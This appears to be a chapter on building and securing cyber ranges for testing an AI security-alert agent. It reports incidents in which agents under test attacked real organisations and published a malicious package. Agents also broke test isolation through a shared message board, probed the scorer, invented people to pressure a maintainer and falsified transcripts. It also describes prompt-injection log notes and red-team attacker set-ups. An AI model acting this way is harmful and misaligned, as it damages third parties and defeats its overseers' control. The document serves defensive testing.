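It is harder to tell whether simulated users behave like people. In *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a university network to distinguish computers used by people from devices such as printers, servers and thermostats, and it was right at least 93% of the time. They then gave it the traffic of the default simulated user from Caldera, a widely used attack-simulation tool. The average scores were between 0.24 and 0.31, where 0.5 or higher counts as human. The scores rose when each simulated user took an hour's break after a random number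 of tasks.

This check is useful but preliminary. The simulated users ran on Linux servers without their usual Windows tasks, which may have lowered their scores. A simulated user that seems human when compared with a thermostat may still look fake to an analyst, or to an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The simulation software itself can give the test away, so Dey, Costé and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range*, control each workstation from outside. They also use language models to write the users' conversations and documents.

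### Generating the copy automatically

Software can build much of the copy. The Swedish range creates its networks from a written description, adding accounts from lists of names and installing programs by script. Software can also check that every machine starts, every account can log in and the planned attack can reach the payroll server.

But it can't easily check whether the description left out something important. The simulator that Li and colleagues generated had no recording for some combinations of situation and action, so it used the most likely outcome, which for an attacker was usually that nothing happened. That may be reasonable for a failed break-in, but Li and colleagues warn that it doesn't generally hold for defenders. If nobody recorded what happens when the badge controller goes offline, a generated copy could make a serious mistake look harmless.

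Someone who knows the real workplace therefore still has to review a generated copy. An easy way to start is to have a night-shift analyst work in it for a few hours and write down everything that looks wrong.

### What happened when the traffic changed

A copy of the workplace can have the right machines and attack but still mislead because its ordinary traffic is unrealistic. In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested this at Thales with an intrusion classifier, a small neural network that sorts records of network traffic. No language-model agent or human operator took part.

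The emulated company had an outer office network with five users and two computers that the attacker already controlled. An inner network behind it contained internal websites, a file server and a DNS server, which looks up the addresses of other machines. Public websites and the attacker's command server were outside the company. The attacker mapped the network, broke into an internal web server and collected data such as password hashes into temporary files. He then had the server send the files to a computer he controlled, passed them on to his command server, and deleted the traces.

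To provide the ground truth, the attack software marked its web requests with a special header. The recorder labelled a flow, meaning one exchange between two machines, as malicious if any of its packets was malicious. The classifier couldn't read the header because it received only 26 measurements of each flow, such as its duration and the size of its packets. A language-model agent that reads web logs might well see such a mark, so the alert company should keep its labels where the agent can't see them.

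Hürten and colleagues recorded four versions of the scenario and trained a classifier on each. The table shows the F1 scores of the classifier trained on dataset A when tested on all four. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The scores cover five classes: harmless traffic and four stages of the attack. UDP is the simple protocol that most DNS queries use.

| Dataset | What was different | Malicious flows | UDP flows | F1 score |
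|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three hours, with actions close together | 9.2% | 20% | 0.88 |
| B | More realistic pauses between actions | 1.5% | 18% | 0.82 |
| C | Like A, but five hours long | 9.3% | 20% | 0.83 |
| D | A flood of unanswered DNS queries | 1.1% | 90% | 0.27 |

On held-out data from A, the classifier recognised nearly all harmless traffic and nearly all flows in which the attacker moved files between machines or sent them out. Its main weakness was confusing the gathering of files with the deletion of traces, which hardly matters for triage because both indicate an intruder.

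The classifier's score collapsed on dataset D, although the attacker had done nothing new. It had learnt what harmless traffic looked like in another copy, and harmless traffic looked different in D, where about 216,000 of the 238,000 flows came from browsers trying to send usage data to an outside address that they couldn't look up. The rarity of attacks doesn't explain the collapse, since attacks were almost as rare in B. D was also possible to learn, as the classifiers trained on B and D scored between 0.74 and 0.78 on their own data.

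An isolated copy could easily produce such a flood by accident, since its browsers can't reach the internet. The alert company should therefore compare the mix of traffic in its copy with a week of its own records before it trusts any score. How close the match has to be is still unknown, because Hürten and colleagues tested a rise in UDP from 20% to 90% of flows and nothing in between. That is a large change, although they write that "even minor changes" in a network can cause a collapse. They also haven't yet tested the classifiers on real traffic.

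### How often attacks happen

The builder also has to decide how many of the events in the copy are attacks. The company set no pass mark for precision because it depends on this share. Suppose an agent has 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning that it wrongly reports 5% of harmless events. If p is the share of events that are attacks, then

precision = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

In a copy where 20% of events are attacks, 10,000 events include 2,000 attacks. The agent finds 1,900 of them and wrongly reports 400 of the 8,000 harmless events, so its precision is 1,900 out of 2,300, or about 83%. If only 1% are attacks, it finds 95 of the 100 and wrongly reports 495 of the 9,900 harmless events, so its precision is 95 out of 590, or about 16%.

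The agent is just as good in the second copy, but the analysts' job is different. In the first copy, about five reports in six are right, so an analyst who approves everything will look competent. Only about one in six is right in the second, and an analyst there may learn to dismiss reports without reading them. To keep 83% precision when 1% of events are attacks, the agent would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

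This also helps explain why the Thales classifier still performed well on dataset B. It raised almost no false alarms there, so having fewer attacks reduced its precision only slightly. But a false-alarm rate measured in one copy applies only to harmless events like those in that copy. If the simulated users never do anything suspicious, the measured rate will be too low, and the formula will give a precision that is too high.

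The company could do some runs with many attacks to find out quickly which kinds the agent misses. It could also do long runs with few attacks to find out how many false reports the analysts receive on a normal shift and what they do with them.

### Choosing what to copy

As Saika and colleagues point out, there is no agreed measure of fidelity for cyber environments, and a detailed replica of every network would cost too much. The company can instead list the features of the workplace that could change a decision by the agent or an analyst, and copy those first. Its list might begin like this:

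| Feature | Decision it could change | What to put in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Badge controller listed as a workstation | The agent isolates it without asking | The same mistake in the inventory, and doors that stop opening |
| Maintenance notes | The agent or an analyst closes a real alert | Genuine notes, outdated ones and planted ones |
| Interruptions | An analyst approves a request without reading it | Phone calls and a shift handover at busy moments |
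| Missing data | The agent takes silence as a sign that all is well | Runs in which some logs stop or arrive late |
| Workload | An analyst skips checks near the end of the shift | 1,000 alerts a day and two analysts per shift |
| Make of the office printers | Probably none | Any printer |

Builders easily overlook interruptions and missing data because they want the copy to work properly. Uber's simulated support desk includes deliberate failures, missing data and ambiguous answers from its tools. The Swedish team had some missing data by accident because the machine through which the attacker entered had no monitoring software, as is the case for some machines on real networks. Nobody noticed until the evaluation was over.

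The company can then test its list by changing one feature at a time. The Swedish team randomly varied the attacker's strategy, the presence of users, and the presence of three minor machines, including the print server. The attacker's strategy had the largest effect on the scores. The presence of users affected most of the scores, but removing the machines made no significant difference. This is better evidence than a builder's guess, but with only about 30 runs per agent, the team could have missed a small effect. The print server would also matter to an attacker who came in through it.

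Hicks and colleagues advise starting with the smallest version that preserves the essential decisions, then adding realism step by step. For the alert company, that version might consist of the payroll server, a dozen laptops, the badge controller and two analysts with a telephone. If the analysts catch fewer seeded errors when the telephone rings, the test should include phone calls.

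## Keeping the test inside the test environment

A leak from the test environment can do more damage when the copy is more faithful. The alert company's copy uses the same machine names as its real network, because the agent and the analysts will see those names at work. If someone leaves a connection open between the two networks, a command to isolate the payroll server could reach the real one. The staged attack is also a hazard, because it needs an intruder capable enough to test the team, and the testers may use another AI agent in that role.

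Nobody knows exactly what a new agent can do before testing it, so it may be capable enough to escape its containment. AI developers who test for dangerous skills add to this risk by switching off safeguards, such as filters that block hacking, to measure what the model can do without them. In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that agents in such tests had reached real systems. At one testing company, nobody had checked that the isolation worked, and a British government institute had given agents more access than they needed. At OpenAI, agents broke through isolation that the company had tested.

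### Isolation that nobody had checked

Anthropic began searching old security tests of its Claude models on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, agents broke into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

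All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The environments came from Irregular, which builds and runs security tests for AI developers. In the prompt, Anthropic told the agent that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither noticed until the review.

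In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

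Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the fictional company shared a real company's name because Irregular's engineers, who normally check for such matches, missed a little-known domain. The same scenario affected other Irregular customers. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models also attacked the real website. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing them.

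None of this required an agent to break out of the test environment, because the environment had an open internet connection. Someone who had tried to load a public website from inside it would probably have found the connection in minutes.

### Access that was too wide

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

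Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

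On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Faulty instructions can't fully explain what happened, because agents went out of bounds even in some runs where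 they had the instructions they needed.

Open access can also spoil the results. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so the nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent. To measure how often an agent misbehaves or succeeds, testers need each run to start without help from earlier runs.

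### Isolation that agents broke

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in environments without internet access, but they could install software from an internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they used this service to leave messages for one another. They then exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, and from there broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tested the environments' isolation beforehand, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), so a routine check for open connections would not have been enough.

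METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The attackers' main aim seems to have been to find out how the automated scorer worked. The figures are approximate because the three investigators had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

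OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a message board used by ExploitGym agents; on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the software service offline and begins repairs |
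| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |

When OpenAI repaired the service, the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed a security flaw without asking why agents that should have been working alone were exchanging messages.

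Tasks that may have no solution made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learnt from the incident.

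### Telling the agent that everything is simulated

Telling an agent "This is a simulation and you have no internet access" is harmless as long as it's true. But a good cyber range is full of realistic details, so an agent that has been told it is in one can dismiss almost any sign of the real world as part of the simulation. If the isolation fails, the agent has an excuse to attack whatever it finds.

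Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, and published the package. When real security scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated. It withdrew this claim in a later assessment, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.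 So the false statement probably contributed, but correcting it might not have prevented the attacks.

Opus 4.7 needed a different correction because it identified the company it was attacking as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. For this model, clues about authorisation seem to have mattered more than clues about what was real.

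Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the second sentence becomes false, but the first still applies. The alert company could tell its agent to act only on machines on a given list, and to stop and call an analyst if it reaches any other system. The agent needs the same rule in its real work, so including it doesn't reveal that this is a test.

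### A procedure for the builder

The alert agent is less dangerous than the agents in these incidents because its task is to defend, and because the company has no reason to switch off the product's safeguards when it wants to know how the product will behave. These safeguards can make a large difference. OpenAI found that using the normal ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But if the testers use an AI agent as the intruder, they are running the same kind of test that went wrong in the summer.

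The company could work through these steps:

1. Test the isolation before every campaign. Someone who didn't build the copy should try to reach a public website, the real payroll server and the real management console of each security tool from several machines in the copy. Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model under test look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. The same check should cover invented names, because somebody may have registered a matching domain since the last campaign.

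2. Allow only listed connections. The agent's language model usually runs on its developer's servers, so that connection has to stay open, and Anthropic wants it to be the only one by default. OpenAI's experience shows that any service on the list can become a way out, so the company should copy software into the range beforehand instead of connecting a download service. It can also host imitation websites inside the copy for the simulated staff. This reduces the risk of the flood of failed address lookups that confused the Thales classifier.

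3. Keep real credentials out. If the company builds its copy by cloning real machines, it clones their stored passwords as well. The administrator's password that somebody left in a script can stay, since it tests the access controls, but it should be a substitute that works only in the copy. The key that gives access to the language model should also stay outside the copy, where the agent can't read it.

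4. State the true scope and make sure that each task has a permitted way to finish. Anthropic asks partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one is blocked. A proving ground can't follow this advice literally, since real analysts sometimes face alerts with missing logs and no clear answer. In such cases the agent should be able to hand the alert to an analyst without losing marks.

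5. Watch outgoing traffic live. Irregular points out that an agent in a hacking test does suspicious things all day, so most monitoring tools raise alarms about behaviour that the test calls for. The boundary is easier to watch. In an isolated copy, any attempt to connect to something not on the list is a reason to stop, whatever the agent is doing. The company should also watch the outside connections of every listed service, since OpenAI's agents got out through one. A monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning is less reliable. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated.

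6. Name the people who can stop a run. The person supervising the range should be able to do so without asking anyone, because a needless stop costs only one run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Restarting should be harder than stopping. The person who approves it should have read what the agents did, and preferably shouldn't be waiting for the results.

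7. Review the transcripts afterwards, all of them if possible. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample. With 6 bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1% has about a 6% chance of including even one of them, and a sample of 10% has a 47% chance. Searching everything is hard too. Anthropic's first search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts by software and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which turned up nothing else as serious. The company should keep its own recording out of the agent's reach, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

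AISI and Anthropic have both adopted parts of this procedure, but neither has yet published evidence of how well the full procedure would contain a determined agent. So automatic blocking at the boundary is worth having even if the agent has clear instructions and a supervisor is watching, because an agent can do a lot in the minutes before a person reads an alert.

### Dividing the work between the tester and its partners

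The alert company may rent its range from one supplier and buy its agent from another. Each could easily assume that someone else has checked the isolation, and a contract that says only "isolated environment" leaves room for the kind of misunderstanding that Anthropic had with Irregular. OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees on scope, internet access, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting with outside testers. Irregular plans to document the set-up of each test with its customers. The alert company could settle the main duties like this:

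| Duty | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Build the isolation | Range supplier |
| Test it before each campaign | The company's own security staff |
| Approve a new outside connection | The company |
| Watch outgoing traffic | Range supplier, with alerts going to the company too |
| Stop a run | The person on duty at either |
| Approve a restart | The company |
| Tell outsiders if the test has reached their systems | The company |

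The builder shouldn't be the only one to check the isolation, because someone who has misunderstood what to close will probably check the wrong thing. If a test affects outsiders, the company should contact them itself, and quickly, since it ordered the test and they may not know that the range supplier exists. Hugging Face reported its intruder to the police, without knowing who it was, five days before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

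The contract should also give the company access to the supplier's logs. Irregular reported publicly that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but gave neither the total number of incidents nor the number of simulations. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", as The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports. He also criticised Irregular for attaching no dates or people's names to the fixes. A customer with the logs could count the incidents itself and check whether the supplier had closed the connection.

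## Putting the agent and its operators under attack

Once the copy is sealed off, the testers can attack it. In the example's main attack so far, an intruder targets the company's machines, stealing a password and moving from a laptop to the payroll server. He could also mislead the agent, disrupt the messages between the agent and the analysts, or wear down the analysts. A team that copes with the plain break-in may still fail against any of these other attacks.

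### Four targets

| Target | Example test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The systems | An intruder with a stolen password moves from a laptop towards the payroll server | The team finds him before he gets there |
| The agent | A log entry tells any AI reader that the machine is under approved maintenance. In another run, the intruder replaces an hour of the laptop's logs with normal-looking ones | The agent reports the alert, and the note or the mismatch as well |
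| The link between agent and analysts | The intruder sets off 40 needless requests for approval and hides a real one among them. In another run, a request never arrives | An analyst decides on the real request in time |
| The analysts | Ten minutes before the payroll run, the agent reports an intruder on the server, the monitoring tool shows nothing wrong, and the payroll manager phones to demand that the server stay online | The analysts check the evidence that would settle the matter, then act on it |

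The planted note and the false logs need different defences. The note contains instructions meant to change what the agent does, so a filter that looks for instructions in log entries might catch it. A false log contains no instructions and simply shows a night without unusual activity, so the agent can detect it only by comparing it with another source, such as the firewall's record of traffic. The testers should therefore falsify one source and leave another intact, because if every source were false, nobody could find the right answer and the run would measure nothing.

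An intruder can flood the analyst with requests even if the agent is working correctly. The intruder makes one server after another look suspicious, the agent asks for approval each time, and by the thirtieth request the analyst is clicking without reading. A lost request is harder to notice. On the Swedish range, some commands failed because the queue was full, and the agents carried on as if the commands had worked. An escalation could disappear in the same way. The testers can drop an escalation on purpose and see whether the agent calls the second analyst after five minutes, as its job description requires.

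When reports conflict, the agent should be right in some runs and the monitoring tool in others. Otherwise the analysts will soon learn which one to believe.

Each attack also needs a harmless counterpart. If one run has a false maintenance note and an intruder, another should have a genuine note and no intruder. An agent that treats every maintenance note as an attack would do very well in the first run but raise too many false alarms to be usable at work.

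It makes sense to test the four targets separately first, because failures are then easier to explain, and then to test them together. Separate tests can miss attacks that combine weaknesses in the software and the agent. In July 2025, a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team found two ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

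### Scripts, people and AI systems as attackers

| Attacker | Realism | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Low: it follows its plan whatever the defenders do | High: the steps are the same every time | Low per run, once someone has written it |
| Human team | High: people adapt, combine flaws and can phone an analyst | Low: they learn the network and get tired | High: days of specialists' pay |
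| AI agent | Fairly high, but often noisy | Medium: it is easy to run again, but the results vary | Low to moderate per run, plus containment |

A scripted attack is the best choice for comparing two versions of the alert agent, since a change in score can't come from a change in the attack. Human attackers are best saved for a few runs near the end, after cheaper attackers have found the obvious weaknesses. AI attackers fit between scripts and people, and they have become much stronger during 2026.

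AISI's range The Last Ones tests whether AI models can carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished it in 2 of 10 attempts.

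AISI describes The Last Ones as small and weakly defended, so it built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two models had done so by December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

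These results are weaker evidence about attacks on a defended company than they seem. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A set-up mistake also let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break through to, though it gave them no logins. Software on the machines blocked some attacks automatically, but no person or AI system was watching and responding, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre added that the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. The alert company wants to find out whether an agent and two analysts would catch such an attacker.

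In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, against Sol's 51%. An AI attacker may therefore be excellent at breaking in but mediocre at hiding, so a security operations center that catches it could still miss a patient human attacker.

The company will also have trouble getting access to the strongest attacking agent, because the public versions of these models have guardrails against cyberattacks that AISI's versions lacked. If the agent refuses parts of its task, the defenders will look better than they are, so the testers should check its transcripts for refusals before they count a test without incidents as a success.

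### Attackers against AI defenders

A range with no defenders can measure an attacker's strength but not the quality of a defence. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without AI agents defending the network. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers.

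The experiments began on MHBench, an open-source range. As in a capture-the-flag exercise, every machine held a flag, and the attacker had 60 minutes to collect them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried three ways of placing the defenders:

| Defenders | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent on a single machine at a likely bottleneck | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the machine |
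| A separate agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent with administrator access to every machine | 0 | 0 |

Guarding only one machine failed because the attacker could use others. On the small network, the defender secured one web server within minutes, but the attacker then used the same flaw in the identical server next to it. The larger network had ten such servers. Another placement guarded a database that the attacker never reached even when nobody defended it. A single agent with access to everything did as well as an agent on every machine and usually cost less, at $1.31 to $6.41 a session compared with $2.15 to $63.

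The defenders got the zeros on the larger network by setting every machine's firewall to reject traffic by default, which left every server unreachable. They had instructions to keep services running but were scored only on the flags, so the zeros overstate how well they did. The alert agent could get the same result by isolating every server at midnight, but payroll, orders and email would stop. The testers therefore need to record whether the simulated staff could still work, as the Swedish team did when it counted the disruption its defence caused.

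Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then moved to two more realistic scenarios supplied by a company called CYBER RANGES. Here they counted the machines over which the attacker gained full control:

| Network | Defender | Machines taken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| One company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| One company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
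| A healthcare provider and a government agency | None | 16, including some outside the planned 15 | About 48 h over several sessions |
| The same two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| The same two organisations | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

While defending the company network, Opus 4.6 changed all the staff passwords and blocked thousands of login attempts, but it left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, searched the records of the defender's commands, and found a new administrator password in plain text. The attacker then used it to take over the company's accounts. Test planners should therefore treat the monitoring tools and everything the defending agent writes down as targets.

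The smaller defender noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, whereas Opus 4.6 had needed about two hours. It also removed malicious software left over from an earlier break-in, which Opus 4.6 had missed. But it changed no passwords, and most of the 66 agents it launched worked on things unrelated to the attack. In the fourth hour, one of them switched off password logins on the defender's own machine without first installing the key that would replace them, which locked the defender out and left it unable to do anything for the rest of the run. The lockout probably didn't decide the outcome, because the attacker had already copied every account's password data after 1 hour and 44 minutes.

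The success of alias2-mini in the last row of the table needs a similar correction. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, both already in place, kept the attacker out. The agent had put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the networks' firewalls, and it was watching the wrong part of the network, but the final score doesn't show these mistakes.

The comparisons with the undefended networks are rough as well. In the company network, the attacker took 11 machines in one undefended session but only 6 in the other, where workstations crashed. It also took 6 when Opus 4.6 was defending. In the scenario with two organisations, the attacker needed several undefended sessions and about 48 hours to take the 16 machines, while each defended run ended within seven hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. One undefended session of 4 hours and 10 minutes yielded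 only 3 machines, and a fall from 3 to 0 is much smaller than a fall from 16.

Each defended scenario on CYBER RANGES was run once per defender model. For MHBench, the paper gives one result per arrangement and doesn't state how many times each was run. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs and call for statistical evaluation. On CYBER RANGES, the defenders also had a 30-minute head start, knew the network and held its administrators' passwords. The attacker was told to be stealthy but made a lot of noise, which the researchers say probably made detection look easier than it would be against a quieter attacker. No human analysts took part.

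The paper declares no competing interests, but six of its nine authors work at Alias Robotics. The company's software ran the agents, and the smaller model is named after it. The other three authors work at CYBER RANGES, which sells cyber ranges and so benefits from the argument that ordinary ones have become too easy. None of this makes the results wrong. The detailed accounts of how each defence failed are useful, and they are better evidence than the percentages.

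During development, when the defenders blocked the attacking agent, it turned to the platform that hosted the range and to the defender's own machine, until the researchers declared both out of scope. In another run, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained the administrators' passwords. An AI attacker and defender therefore need separate machines, and the boundary controls should also cover the platform that hosts the range.

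### How the choice of attacker changes the score

A defence can look perfect or hopeless depending on the attacker. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, tested one automated defence against several kinds of AI attacker in the CybORG simulator. The defence, which they describe as the strongest published for this scenario, consisted of five cooperating agents that investigate machines and restore those showing signs of a break-in. Each attacker had 200 attempts of up to 500 steps, and an attempt succeeded if the attacker took over at least one machine through its own actions.

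| Attacker | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% |
| Best of 14 language models alone | 30% |
| Language model and reinforcement learning together | 91% to 100% |

In the combined attacker, the language model sets a goal about every 20 steps and a small trained network chooses each action. One of the weakest language models, with 1.7 billion parameters, succeeded in 1% of attempts on its own and in 100% as part of the combined attacker. A company that tested this defence only with the reinforcement-learning attacker would have found no successful attacks.

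The 0% is partly due to how the experiment was set up. Shaikh and colleagues designed the training rewards for the combined attacker and didn't tune them for the attacker that used reinforcement learning alone, which learnt to keep looking for new machines. They also conclude that language models alone can't sustain an attack in many stages. AISI's results show that the strongest models can, though the conclusion may hold for the openly available models that Shaikh and colleagues tested, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. They ran their tests in one simulation with ten possible actions, so their percentages are weak evidence of what would happen on a real network.

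An attacker can also change during a single test. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 people played against an attacking program that learnt as it played. The participants were software and IT workers recruited through the online job site Mechanical Turk. In each of 40 rounds, a participant chose one of six cloud systems to guard while the program chose one to attack. About two thirds of the program's choices were random in the first ten rounds, but only 8% were in the last ten.

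Half of the participants also saw forecasts of where an attack might lead. They protected 85.9% of the data by value, and the others protected 85.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment left little room for a larger difference, because a participant could lose at most one system per round, which kept every score near the top of the scale. With 40 people in each group, only a fairly large effect could have been detected. Participants had also picked their own version of the game from the job listings, so the groups may have differed from the start.

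The average hid changes over time. Automated defenders did better than people in rounds 11 to 20, and people did slightly better in the last ten, when the attacker was at its best. These gaps were small, and Aref and colleagues don't treat them as proof. Still, if the attacker takes half the night to reach full strength, the alert company should avoid averaging the results over the whole night.

The clearest result was that participants tended not to guard a system again after failing to defend it. They returned to it only 13% of the time with forecasts and 8% without them, compared with the 17% expected from random choice. After a successful defence, they returned 36% and 27% of the time. The automated defenders showed no such pattern. An intruder who knew about this habit would attack the same system again after a successful attack. A six-system game with online workers is very different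 from a SOC, but an exercise could easily test for the habit by having the intruder return to the payroll clerk's laptop an hour after the analysts clean it up.

### Staying in scope when the task is hard

An agent can also do damage without any attacker if it can't finish its task by permitted means and looks for others. This has happened on real systems during testing, and AISI has since built a simulation to measure it. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave the agent a summary of earlier failed attempts and ran it without internet access. The simulation included software projects that were outside the agent's scope but open to a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach the people who use it.

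Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra deceived developers with invented people and used fake accounts to post comments disputing correct security reviews. AISI had switched off the provider's safeguards, which should normally block such behaviour, so the figures describe the model's tendencies and not the product that customers use. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks.

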